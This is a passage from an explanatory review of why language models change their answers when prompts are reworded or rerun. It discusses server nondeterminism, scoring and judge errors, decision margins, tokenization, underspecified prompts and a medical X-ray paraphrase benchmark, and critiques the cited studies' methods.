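The flips were concentrated in certain kinds of request. When Larsen sorted Llama's results by keyword, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted text were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were. A paraphrase study with many copyright requests would therefore find many flips even if the paraphrases had no effect.

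Larsen also checked how reliable a single run is. For Llama at temperature zero, one run gave the same label as the majority of five runs for 98.7% of requests. At temperature 1.0, one run matched the majority for 90.3% and three runs for 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate reliability because the runs being tested were also counted in the majority. All four models are small and date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates may not apply to the largest current chatbots.

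Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the seed should have had no effect, yet 5% to 12% of requests still flipped (first row of the table).

### Server arithmetic

The scores that greedy decoding compares can differ slightly from run to run. Computers store most fractional numbers to a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first and then adding 8 to 1230 gives 1238, which rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs a vast number of additions for every token.

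The operations that turn a prompt into scores rarely depend on which part of a graphics chip finishes first. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data and got exactly the same result every time. The post argues against the common explanation that these flips occur because the chip works in parallel and adds partial results in whatever order they finish.

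The number of other people using the service does vary. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, which tends to be larger at busy times. With a large batch, each of the chip's processing cores can compute whole sums. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split a long sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and add up the partial results. Splitting the sum doesn't change its terms, but it changes the order in which they are added, and therefore the rounding.

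The chatbot may therefore score words slightly differently for a customer who asks about headphones at a busy moment than for one who sends the identical message at night. This rounding difference can reverse the order of "Yes" and "Unfortunately" if their scores are almost tied, but it has no visible effect if "Yes" is well ahead.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, so counting distinct texts can greatly overstate the number of changed labels.

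The company then replaced the relevant kernels (small programs that run on the graphics chip) with batch-invariant ones, which add the terms in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The new kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. In sets of 50 trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, the normal mode gave as many as 18 distinct outputs, while the deterministic mode always gave one, with an average slowdown of 34%. SGLang also lets the user set a seed for each request, which makes sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero.

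While these experiments compare texts, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compares labels. Kadadekar ran the same prompts through three small models at temperature zero in batches of different sizes. Batching changed 0.51% of the labels on safety prompts and 0.14% on ordinary test questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent flips by hand and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour, which lowered the safety figure to about 0.16%. The corrected rate is approximate because a single reviewer made those judgements.

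In a larger comparison of 15 models, the share of safety labels that changed ranged from zero to 2.39%, and results on safety prompts were no more likely to change overall than results on ordinary questions. These are automatic counts without the manual correction. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often batching changed its output at all, with a correlation of 0.91.

Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts that had seemed to flip in the first study. With the standard kernels, 22 of them changed label again. With batch-invariant kernels, none did, and the texts in every pair were identical. This is strong evidence that the standard kernels caused those 22 flips, though it comes from one version of one serving program on one type of chip.

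The 0.16% rate is far below the 5% to 12% that Larsen found at temperature zero. Some of the gap comes from how changes are counted. Larsen counts a request if any of its five labels differs, and there are three possible labels, which leaves more room for change. The models were also different. Larsen's figures also include the judge model's errors, whereas Kadadekar's manual check was meant to remove labelling errors.

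### The parser

The other 46 of Kadadekar's 63 apparent flips came from the automatic scoring. Typically, the chatbot refused in different words and the scoring program failed to recognise the refusal. A program searching for "I can't" with a straight apostrophe would also miss the same words with a curly one. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 138 v2*, which documents the underlying experiments, records a correction that makes the refusal detector treat curly quotation marks like straight ones.

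Such errors are a particular problem in tests of rewording, because a new wording can change the format of the reply without changing the model's decision. Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) separated these two effects in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. They asked eight open models to sort 4,000 short news items into four categories and to reply in JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read. The reply had to contain the category, a supporting phrase copied from the news item and a list of three key terms. They worded the instructions in four ways, keeping the requirements the same, and ran each version three times at a temperature of 0.2.

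Qwen 2.5 7B's replies contained readable JSON 98.6% of the time with the original instructions, but only 31.2% of the time with one of the paraphrases. Yet when the researchers searched the replies for a category name, whether or not the JSON was intact, the category matched the one given under the original instructions 94.1% of the time. In a typical failure, the model correctly chose "Sports" but left out the brackets around the list of key terms. A strict parser would have rejected that reply, and if unreadable replies had been counted as wrong, the model would have appeared to lose most of its accuracy because of the paraphrase.

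The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama 3 8B's share of readable JSON fell from 94.7% to 14.8% under the same paraphrase, while Mistral 7B and Hermes 3 stayed above 95% under all four versions.

Olmo 3 7B looked like an exception, with categories that matched across wordings only 20% to 35% of the time, but this low agreement may come largely from replies in which the parser found no category. When the original instructions were run three times, the category was the same in all three runs for only 34.0% of the items, almost exactly the share for which all three runs gave readable JSON (34.7%). Maiti and Chowdhury instead take the low agreement as a sign that rewording affected the model's decisions as well as its format.

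Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, report a more extreme case of format change. They wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts and ran them on five small models from 2025 at temperature zero. When a prompt called for a bare label or a single choice, the models often answered its variants in conversational prose. Only about 22% of the replies to these variants contained the correct label as a whole word, and the rest contained none of the permitted answers.

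This is a serious problem for a program that expects one word. It is weaker evidence that the models switched to a different answer, since a search for exact words can't distinguish a wrong answer from a right one that is worded differently. The result also depends on how the variants handled the request for a bare label. If a rewording drops or softens that request, the prompt is underspecified and prose is a reasonable reply.

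### The judge model

Judge models also make errors. Larsen had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies from two of the four models. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 replies, but because both labelled most replies as refusals, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance in the same way as the Fleiss version, is (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62.

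Much of the disagreement was about strictness. Llama 70B labelled 940 replies as refusals that Claude labelled as full compliance, and the reverse happened six times. A judge that is equally lenient with every reply shifts the refusal rate but doesn't necessarily create flips. A judge creates flips when it labels similar replies differently. Switching the judge from Claude to Llama 70B raised the share of requests that flipped on Llama 3.1 8B from 27.3% to 32%.

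Counting only the replies on which the judges agreed lowered the two models' combined flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. As Larsen points out, this 9.3-point drop should not be read as the amount of judge error. The filter keeps any errors that both judges make, and it removes replies that really were borderline. It also leaves fewer labels per request, which gives fewer chances to see a flip.

Replies that match character for character are a cleaner test, because any difference in their labels must come from the judge. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical replies to 643 of the 876 requests, and Claude gave mixed labels to only one of those sets. About 44 of the other 233 requests flipped, so nearly all of this model's flips came with a change in the text. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to only 154 requests, and Claude gave mixed labels to nine of those sets (5.8%). If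 the judge was equally unreliable on the rest, it alone would have produced flips on about 51 of the 876 requests, compared with the 81 (9.2%) that Larsen observed.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much the judge contributed to the 20-run figures. Over all temperatures, Claude gave conflicting labels to 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama replies and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen 2.5 replies. If such errors fell evenly on all replies, 20 labels would produce a false flip on about 4% of Llama's requests and 31% of Qwen 2.5's. Qwen 2.5's observed figure was only 26.3%, so the errors must cluster on certain replies. Judge error therefore probably explains a small part of Llama's instability and possibly a large part of Qwen 2.5's. Larsen couldn't run this check on the other two models. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably added to its errors and is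 easy to avoid.

The flip rate also depends on how responses are labelled. With three labels (full compliance, partial compliance and refusal), an average of 24.9% of requests flipped across the four models. Counting partial compliance as full compliance reduced this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal reduced it to 11.4%, less than half the three-label rate.

Judges are also language models, so the wording of their instructions can change their verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on choosing the better of two replies, using two equivalent sets of instructions, 20 times each on ten questions. The majority verdict differed between the two sets on two questions with GPT-4o mini and on three with GPT-4.1 mini. Ten questions are too few for a reliable rate, and choosing the better of two replies is harder than checking one against a known answer. But a researcher who pastes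 each reworded question into the judge's prompt also changes the judge's input.

### How much sensitivity better scoring removes

*Flaw or Artifact?* makes the broadest case that scoring methods have made models seem more sensitive to wording than they are. The researchers gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates and greedy decoding. The templates varied the instructions around each question but not the question itself. In the multiple-choice tests, they also varied how the options were marked and how the model was told to state its choice. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

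The researchers scored the replies with conventional rules and then with a judge model that had the correct answer in front of it. For the open models on multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options and ignored the written reply, a shortcut with the weaknesses described earlier. By that method, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Most of these questions have four options, so 25% is about what guessing would achieve. With the judge model, Gemma's average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range of the judged scores as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a slip for 1.7.)

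The rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates. The average correlation between rankings rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

A judge model isn't always necessary. On a mathematics benchmark, the conventional method used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were about as stable with it (0.96) as with the judge. Older models can improve too, as the standard deviation for Llama 2 7B, from 2023, fell from 14 points to less than 2.

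These results are good evidence that crude scoring produced much of the variation in accuracy reported for such models. But the paper also concludes that sensitivity to wording may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models. The best evidence against this is the paper's own human check, in which three students judged the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Over the six benchmarks, only 73% of questions had the same result, right or wrong, under every template. On GPQA Diamond the figure was 52%. On ARC-Challenge, where the model was Gemma 2, it was 86%, so about one question in seven changed between right and wrong even though the model's average accuracy had hardly moved.

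Labelling errors can't explain much of this on ARC-Challenge, where the annotators agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). They may explain more on NarrativeQA, a test of questions about stories, where kappa was 0.69 and 66% of questions had the same result throughout. Faghih and colleagues found a similar contrast on paraphrased mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, lost 4.4 points of accuracy, but its mismatch rate, which measures disagreement on individual questions, was 17.7%.

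In the human check, the researchers ran each template only once per question, so some of the 27% of questions with mixed results may be mixed only because the model's answers vary between runs of the same wording. It is impossible to tell how many from this or any other study that runs each wording once.

### A test that separates the causes

The remedy is to run every wording several times, including the original, and check whether labels differ more between wordings than within one. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar similarly note in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that answers to identical queries can differ by chance, so a test of an altered input must look for a change larger than chance would produce.

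For a yes/no label, the comparison takes a simple form. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities of a yes under two wordings. Two runs of wording *i* disagree with probability 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and one run of each wording disagree with probability *p*₁(1 − *p*₂) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₁). Subtracting the average disagreement within wordings from the disagreement between them gives

excess disagreement = (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

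which is zero when the rewording has no effect on the probabilities, however noisy the model is. For the two sampled replies about headphones at the start of this section, it is 0.03², or about 0.001.

Suppose the shop runs each of the two messages ten times and gets nine yeses for the first and six for the second. If it pairs every run of one message with every run of the other, 42% of the pairs disagree. When it pairs runs of the same message, 20% disagree for the first message and 53% for the second, an average of 37%. Disagreement between the messages is only about 5 percentage points higher than this average, so most of the apparent flips would have occurred without any rewording. Ten runs of each wording on one question give only a rough estimate, so the shop would need to average this difference over many questions.

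Maiti and Chowdhury included such a control, running the original instructions three times. For Qwen 2.5, all three runs gave the same category for 97.7% of the news items, so any two runs disagreed on at most 2.3%. The original and the paraphrase that broke the JSON disagreed on 5.9%. Rerun noise therefore accounts for less than half of that disagreement, and the rest comes from the new wording or from categories that the parser missed.

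The same logic applies to studies of what a message says about the user. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased a single sentence, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference between the two rates is too small to distinguish from chance. Without the second figure, the first would look like evidence of gender bias. Studies that change gender therefore need a paraphrase for comparison, just as studies of paraphrasing need an unchanged prompt.

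Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap to judge whether an excess is larger than chance would produce. They draw a new set of questions at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result, doing this 1,000 times. Each draw keeps a question together with all its variants, because ten replies to one question provide much less information than one reply to each of ten questions.

The runs should use the temperature and system prompt that real users get. Mixing the wordings in random order helps keep a busy hour on the server from affecting only one of them. A deterministic mode removes the server's part of the noise, but it hides how close a decision was, since a model that gives "Yes" only a slightly higher probability than "No" will then answer "Yes" every time.

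The judge that labels the replies should run at temperature zero and be given the original question with every reply, whichever wording produced it, so that the edit can't influence the judge directly. Running the judge twice on a few hundred replies gives an estimate of its inconsistency. People should check a sample of the labels without knowing which wording produced each reply. The sample should include replies that seemed stable as well as apparent flips, because a parser that misses a phrase can hide a real flip as easily as it can create a false one.

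## Why a small edit can tip the model's decision

Some answer changes remain after researchers account for rerun noise and scoring errors, and these come from the wording. Whether an edit changes the answer depends on how far the model's first answer was ahead of the alternatives in score, and how much the edit shifts those scores.

### The margin between yes and no

For a question that the model answers with an opening "Yes" or "No", the margin is

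*m* = score(yes) − score(no)

where the scores are the logits of the two words. Greedy decoding picks "Yes" if *m* is positive and "No" if it is negative, so the label flips when an edit changes the sign of *m*. If no other word is a serious candidate, softmax gives

*P*(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*))

Suppose the first customer's question about headphones has a margin of 0.3, which makes the probability of a yes 0.57. A rewording that lowers the margin by 0.5 takes it to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, and greedy decoding now answers no. Had the margin been 4, the same rewording would have lowered it to 3.5 and the probability from 0.98 to 0.97, and no customer would have noticed. (Changing the numerical precision of the arithmetic moves the scores as well, but only by about 0.03 in the analysis in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026).)

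A chatbot can say yes in several ways. *FLIP* (2026) defines the margin between two sets of words by comparing the total probability of each set. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.25, "Sure" 0.20, "Certainly" 0.15 and "Unfortunately" 0.30. The three yes words add up to 0.60, so the margin is ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69 in favour of yes. Greedy decoding still opens with "Unfortunately", because that is the most probable single word. An edit that moved a little probability from "Sure" to "Yes" would flip the label without raising the total probability of the yes words.

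Flips do cluster where margins are small. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked four models yes/no questions about pictures, with and without an unrelated passage from Wikipedia after the question. The closer the original margin was to zero, the more often the answer changed. The passage also had a consistent effect on the margins, which followed a straight line:

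new margin ≈ *a* × old margin + *b*

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model from 2023, on questions about whether an object appears in a picture, the added passage multiplied the model's margin for yes by 0.55 (*a*) and then shifted it towards no by 1.05 (*b* = −1.05). A yes with a margin of 1.5 became a no at about −0.2, while a yes with a margin of 4 fell to 1.15 and stayed a yes. Any yes with a margin below 1.9 was likely to flip. Adding a passage is a bigger change than paraphrasing, but the result shows that irrelevant wording can shift answers in one direction rather than at random.

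For a yes/no answer, a small margin is the same as high uncertainty, and *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found that uncertainty predicted paraphrase flips fairly well. But answers with a large margin can also flip. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered "Is there pleural effusion?" with a margin of 8.75, equivalent to a 99.98% probability of yes. For "Is pleural fluid present?", which means the same, the margin was −0.625, which flipped the answer to no. A flip rate would count this the same as a move from 0.1 to −0.1 because, as *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) points out, flip rates record only whether an answer crossed the boundary.

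### From a change in wording to a change in margin

Inside the model, the prompt becomes a long list of numbers called a representation, which each layer of the network updates. After the last layer, the score of each word is a weighted sum of these numbers, with a separate set of weights *w* for each word. The change in margin is therefore

Δ*m* = (*w*_yes − *w*_no) · Δ*z*

where Δ*z* is the change in the final representation and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the representation has only two numbers and the difference in weights is (0.5, −0.2). An edit that changes the representation by (−1, 0) lowers the margin by 0.5. An edit that changes it by (2, 5) has no effect, because 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0, although this change is more than five times as large. What matters is how far the edit moves the representation in the one direction that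 separates yes from no.

At earlier layers the relation is only approximate, because the rest of the network still has to process the change:

Δ*m* ≈ gradient · Δ*h*

Here Δ*h* is the change at that layer, and the gradient lists how fast the margin responds to a tiny change in each number. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply this first-order approximation to the log probability of the correct answer. It follows that the change can be no larger than the length of the gradient times the length of Δ*h*, as far as the approximation holds. (The same linear reasoning appears in a well-known account of inputs built to fool a model.)

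The approximation is reliable only for small changes, but the smallest possible edit to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Adding one shifts the position of every token after it. Liu and Chu acknowledge that a linear formula may be inaccurate for something as complex as a language model.

Liu and Chu measured Δ*h*, the difference between a model's representations of two equivalent prompts, in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the two representations grew from almost nothing in the first layers to about 70 in the last. In an image classifier, by contrast, representations of pictures from the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart. The comparison is weak because they rescaled the classifier's representations to a standard length but apparently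 didn't do so for the language models, whose representations tend to grow longer from layer to layer. A large distance also doesn't show that the score changes, because it only raises the limit on how much the score can change.

Sadanandan and Behzadan used a separate medical language model to measure how similar each paraphrased X-ray question was to its original. The average similarity was 0.966 for pairs where the model's answer flipped and 0.969 for pairs where it didn't. This difference was reliable but far too small to predict individual flips, as one would expect if the direction of a change matters more than its size.

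### How one token commits the reply

The model chooses each token based on the ones it has already written, so a tiny shift in the probability gap between the top candidates for the first token can change the whole reply. Once it has written "Unfortunately", the most probable continuation is a reason for refusing, even if the shop's policy doesn't contain one.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested how much a model's answer depends on its first token. They asked 16 open models factual questions, then repeated the ones each model got wrong, supplying the first token of the correct answer and letting the model continue. Excluding single-token answers, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token lowered accuracy, and a neutral opening phrase made no difference.

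The first token of a correct answer is also a hint, so some of these corrections may reflect the hint more than what the model already knew. But supplying that token fixed about two-thirds of the errors when it had been the model's second to fifth choice, and less than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand. In the first group, a modest change in the scores could have led to a different complete answer. Sok and colleagues did not reword the questions, so their experiment shows how much changing the first token can affect the answer, but not how often rewording changes that token.

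Later tokens can matter in the same way. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) uses the term "forking token" for a point where the choice of one word changes the likely content of the rest of the reply. Longer replies have more of these points, so an edit has more chances to change the outcome.

Many word changes, however, don't affect the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) notes that a model is often uncertain between "company" and "company's", or between synonyms, and that methods based on uncertainty alone wrongly count these as forks. It proposes swapping in the other token, letting the model finish the text several times and checking whether the outcome changes. By that test, the choice between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" in the Feynman experiment would probably not count as a fork.

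### Does reasoning first help?

The intermediate text a reasoning model writes could reduce the effect of an edit, because the model may restate both wordings of the question in the same way. It could also increase the effect, because each additional sentence is another point where the reasoning for the two wordings can diverge.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, tried to settle this mathematically. They treat reasoning as *K* repeated steps, each of which takes in the original question and the result of the previous step. Let *C* limit how much a change in the question can change the result of one step, and let γ, which they assume is below 1, limit how much of a change in one result carries over to the next. After *K* steps, the effect of an edit of size 1 is at most

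*A*γᴷ + *C*(1 − γᴷ) / (1 − γ)

where *A* is the largest effect after the first step. They conclude that more steps reduce the effect of an edit but never remove it. The formula supports neither claim. By the paper's own definitions *A* cannot exceed *C*, and in that case the limit rises with the number of steps. With *A* = *C* = 1 and γ = 0.5, it is 1.5 after one step and approaches 2. And an upper limit above zero doesn't prove that any effect remains. The assumption of smooth steps is also doubtful, since a model that reasons in words must pick one token or another.

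Their experiments are more informative. They gave each model many differently worded prompts for the same questions and measured the spread of its answers with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree. The best comparison is between Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the entropy was 0.366 for the ordinary model and 0.158 for the reasoning version. The reasoning version was also much more accurate there, which limits how much its answers can vary, because correct answers to the same question agree. But the entropy also fell, from 0.467 to 0.371, on the hard science questions of GPQA, where the two models had nearly the same accuracy (26.6% and 28.5%).

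The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measures how consistently models get a given fact right with and without reasoning. Reasoning made GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models trained for it more consistent, but it made three Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, less consistent. This measure is related to whether a model keeps the same label when a question is reworded, but it is not identical.

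There is little direct evidence from recent chatbots. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each flipped on one pair with or without reasoning, and Qwen3.5 never flipped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each flipped on one pair, only with reasoning. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a substantial effect of reasoning in either direction.

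### Token boundaries and layout

The size and direction of a shift depend on what the edit changes in the input. In Liu and Chu's tests, typos, which break up familiar tokens, moved the representation further than extra spaces or stray punctuation did. Replacing one to three words with synonyms moved it least. (They illustrate this order with Qwen 1.5 4B, and a paraphrase of the whole sentence might rank higher.)

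In extreme cases, adding a single space is enough to change the answer. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from 2022, answered a question about "TheNitrome" with a description of curry. When the question had a space after "The", the model correctly described a video game studio.

Tokenization doesn't cause every flip of this kind. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked models to count how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 when spaces separated the words and 10 when commas did. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8 with spaces and 10 with commas. In the lists with spaces, every "apple" was exactly one token, so words being split into several tokens can't explain the wrong answers.

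Venkatesh then looked for the correct count inside the models with linear probes, simple formulas that try to predict a quantity from the model's representation. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes recovered the count almost perfectly through most of the network and still did well at the final layer. Near the end of the network, the leading number was briefly 10, until a later block replaced it with 14. Switching off the blocks that wrote the wrong number changed the output, which is good evidence that they were responsible. A probe shows only that the information is present, and the experiment used very small models on a simple task, counting apples. Still, it shows how a model can contain the right answer and give it in one format but not in another.

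### Familiar phrasings

Language models learn to predict text, so they assign higher probabilities to phrasings that were common in their training data. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) studied this in multiple-choice tests that score a model by the probability it gives to each option's exact words. If the correct option uses an unusual phrase, a model that knows the fact may still give a higher probability to a wrong option.

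To separate the effect of knowledge from that of phrasing, researchers trained two English models with 1 billion parameters each. One learned from ordinary web text. The other learned from the same text after a language model had translated it into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept most of the content. The first model scored 72.3% on ARC-Easy, the easier counterpart of ARC-Challenge, and the second scored 70.0%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, they scored 44.5% and 40.1%.

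Their remedy, ParaEval, generates up to five paraphrases of every option, right or wrong, and scores each option by the wording to which the model assigns the highest probability. With this method, the two models scored 70.4% and 70.3% on ARC-Easy, and the second model moved slightly ahead on HellaSwag, at 42.7% to 41.5%. Scores also moved closer together for English and Spanish models with up to 8 billion parameters trained on matching texts. On MMLU, the gap between the 8-billion-parameter models shrank from 3.4 points to 0.4. The researchers report similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

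Another experiment found larger effects, but they are harder to interpret. Rewording only the correct option, and keeping the most probable of its six wordings, raised accuracy on ARC questions by about 8 points for the smallest model and 14 for the larger ones. Rewording only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. The researchers take the gains as a sign that many apparent errors come from phrasing. But any option will do better if it has six wordings to choose from and its rivals have one. When every option had the same number of wordings, the smallest English model's score on ARC-Easy fell slightly, because awkward wording in the wrong options had been helping it.

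In ParaEval, the models tended to assign higher probability to short, standard terms, such as "streak test", than to longer descriptions, such as one of dragging a mineral across a tile. This is partly because every extra token lowers the probability of a phrase. A chatbot that writes its own reply doesn't have to score someone else's wording, so ParaEval is better evidence about benchmark scores than about changed answers in conversation. It does show that the probability of an answer depends on its phrasing as well as its content.

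However, having seen a particular sentence in training may not help. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared how consistently models handled paraphrases of sentences from their training data and paraphrases of sentences they had not seen. The models were no more consistent on the familiar ones. Seeing a sentence once is different from knowing a common turn of phrase, and it seems to offer little protection against the effects of rewording.

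### Unstated tasks and labels

Liu and Chu also separated the effect of the question from that of the template, the fixed text around it. In nine of their 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the scores than the question did. This is partly expected, since the template indicates what kind of text should come next, such as a letter, a word or a full sentence.

Many studies of prompt sensitivity have used templates that barely specify the task. A typical template for judging film reviews contains little besides the review, with no instruction or list of permitted labels, so the model may continue the review instead of judging it. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that such underspecified prompts account for much of the sensitivity reported in the literature.

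One study compared ten minimal prompts with ten instruction prompts, which state the task and list the labels, on three text classification datasets and four multiple-choice datasets. It tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions. On the multiple-choice tests, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2% to 3% across the instruction prompts. Average accuracy on these tests was only 3% higher with instructions, so the instructions mainly made the results more stable.

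Results for text classification were more mixed. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, all the models did worse with instruction prompts than with minimal ones. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 2 13B also did worse with instruction prompts on sentiment and emotion, and in several cases the results varied more. Most of these exceptions involved models without instruction training, which may handle longer instructions poorly. Adding two examples per class stabilised the results more consistently than instructions did.

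Low label probabilities help explain the instability. Under minimal prompts, the permitted labels often had probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹, so the researchers were choosing between words the model was very unlikely to write. Pecher and colleagues describe decisions based on such values as more or less random, which goes a little too far because the margin depends on the ratio of two probabilities. For example, 10⁻⁶ against 10⁻⁹ gives a margin of 6.9. Llama 3.2 3B did well on film reviews despite very low label probabilities. But prompts with higher label probabilities were generally more accurate, with a correlation of 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.34 for Llama 2 13B.

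Pecher and colleagues also tested whether minimal prompts affect only the model's output or also the processing before it. They trained a classifier on the representations at each layer to predict the correct label. On the multiple-choice tests, these classifiers were about 10% less accurate with minimal prompts, and their accuracy varied more from prompt to prompt, but on film reviews and news there was little difference. The November 2026 version of the paper therefore concludes that underspecification degrades the model's internal processing. This conclusion differs from the abstract released in February.

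The ten prompts in each set were complete rewrites, so the researchers did not test typos or single-word changes. Even a clear instruction doesn't always remove all sensitivity. Errica and colleagues listed the permitted classes in their prompts and still found texts whose label changed with the wording. If the shop's system prompt doesn't say what counts as returnable, or whether the chatbot should give a definite yes or no, each customer's phrasing has more influence over the answer.

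### A large test with X-ray questions

The most detailed study of a flip's path through a model comes from medicine. Sadanandan and Behzadan built PSF-Med, a dataset of 26,850 questions and 92,856 question-paraphrase pairs, from 9,785 chest X-rays taken in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and GPT-5 mini checked them. A second judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 mini on 91.6% of a sample of 500.

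They report results for nine models, though their main table has ten rows. Flip rates ranged from 3.3% to 36.8% of paraphrases. The lowest rate came from MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, after the researchers had fine-tuned it (trained it further). The next table gives the rates for the medical models they did not fine-tune.

| Model | United States | Spain | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
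| MedGemma 27B | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 11.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| CheXOne | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | no usable result | 12.4% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | not reported |

GPT-5 mini flipped on 19.3% of the American paraphrases and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 22.8%. These rates cannot be compared with the others, because these two general models received only the 500 questions on which the tested models had flipped most.

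The kind of edit mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Swapping a term for a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", changed the answer 6% to 8% of the time, and rearranging the sentence changed it 10% to 15% of the time. The highest rates, 25% to 35%, came from changing how the question asks whether something is present, such as "Is there any sign of X?" instead of "Is there X?" Sadanandan and Behzadan call these edits "negation-adjacent" and say they removed pairs with opposite meanings. Some of the remaining pairs may still differ in meaning, since faulty paraphrases are most likely to be missed in this category, and a strict reader might say that "any sign" requires less evidence for a yes.

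A model can also have a low flip rate because it ignores the X-ray. The researchers replaced each image with a blank one and counted how often the answer stayed the same. For questions about whether a finding is present, MedGemma 27B gave the same answer 85.0% of the time and MedGemma 4B did so 66.4% of the time. Substituting another patient's X-ray changed 19.6% of the larger model's answers and 30.8% of the smaller one's. Some agreement is expected, because most findings are absent from most X-rays and "no" is often right for both images. But the difference between the models suggests that the larger one relied more on the text.

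The larger model also flipped less in this part of the study, on 9.4% of questions against 18.2% for the smaller one, and the researchers see a trade-off between stability and use of the image. The evidence for that trade-off is weaker, because it rests on three models and because MedGemma 27B flips more often than MedGemma 4B on the American and Spanish images in the table above. Flips are counted per question here and per paraphrase in the table, but that difference alone is unlikely to reverse the order.

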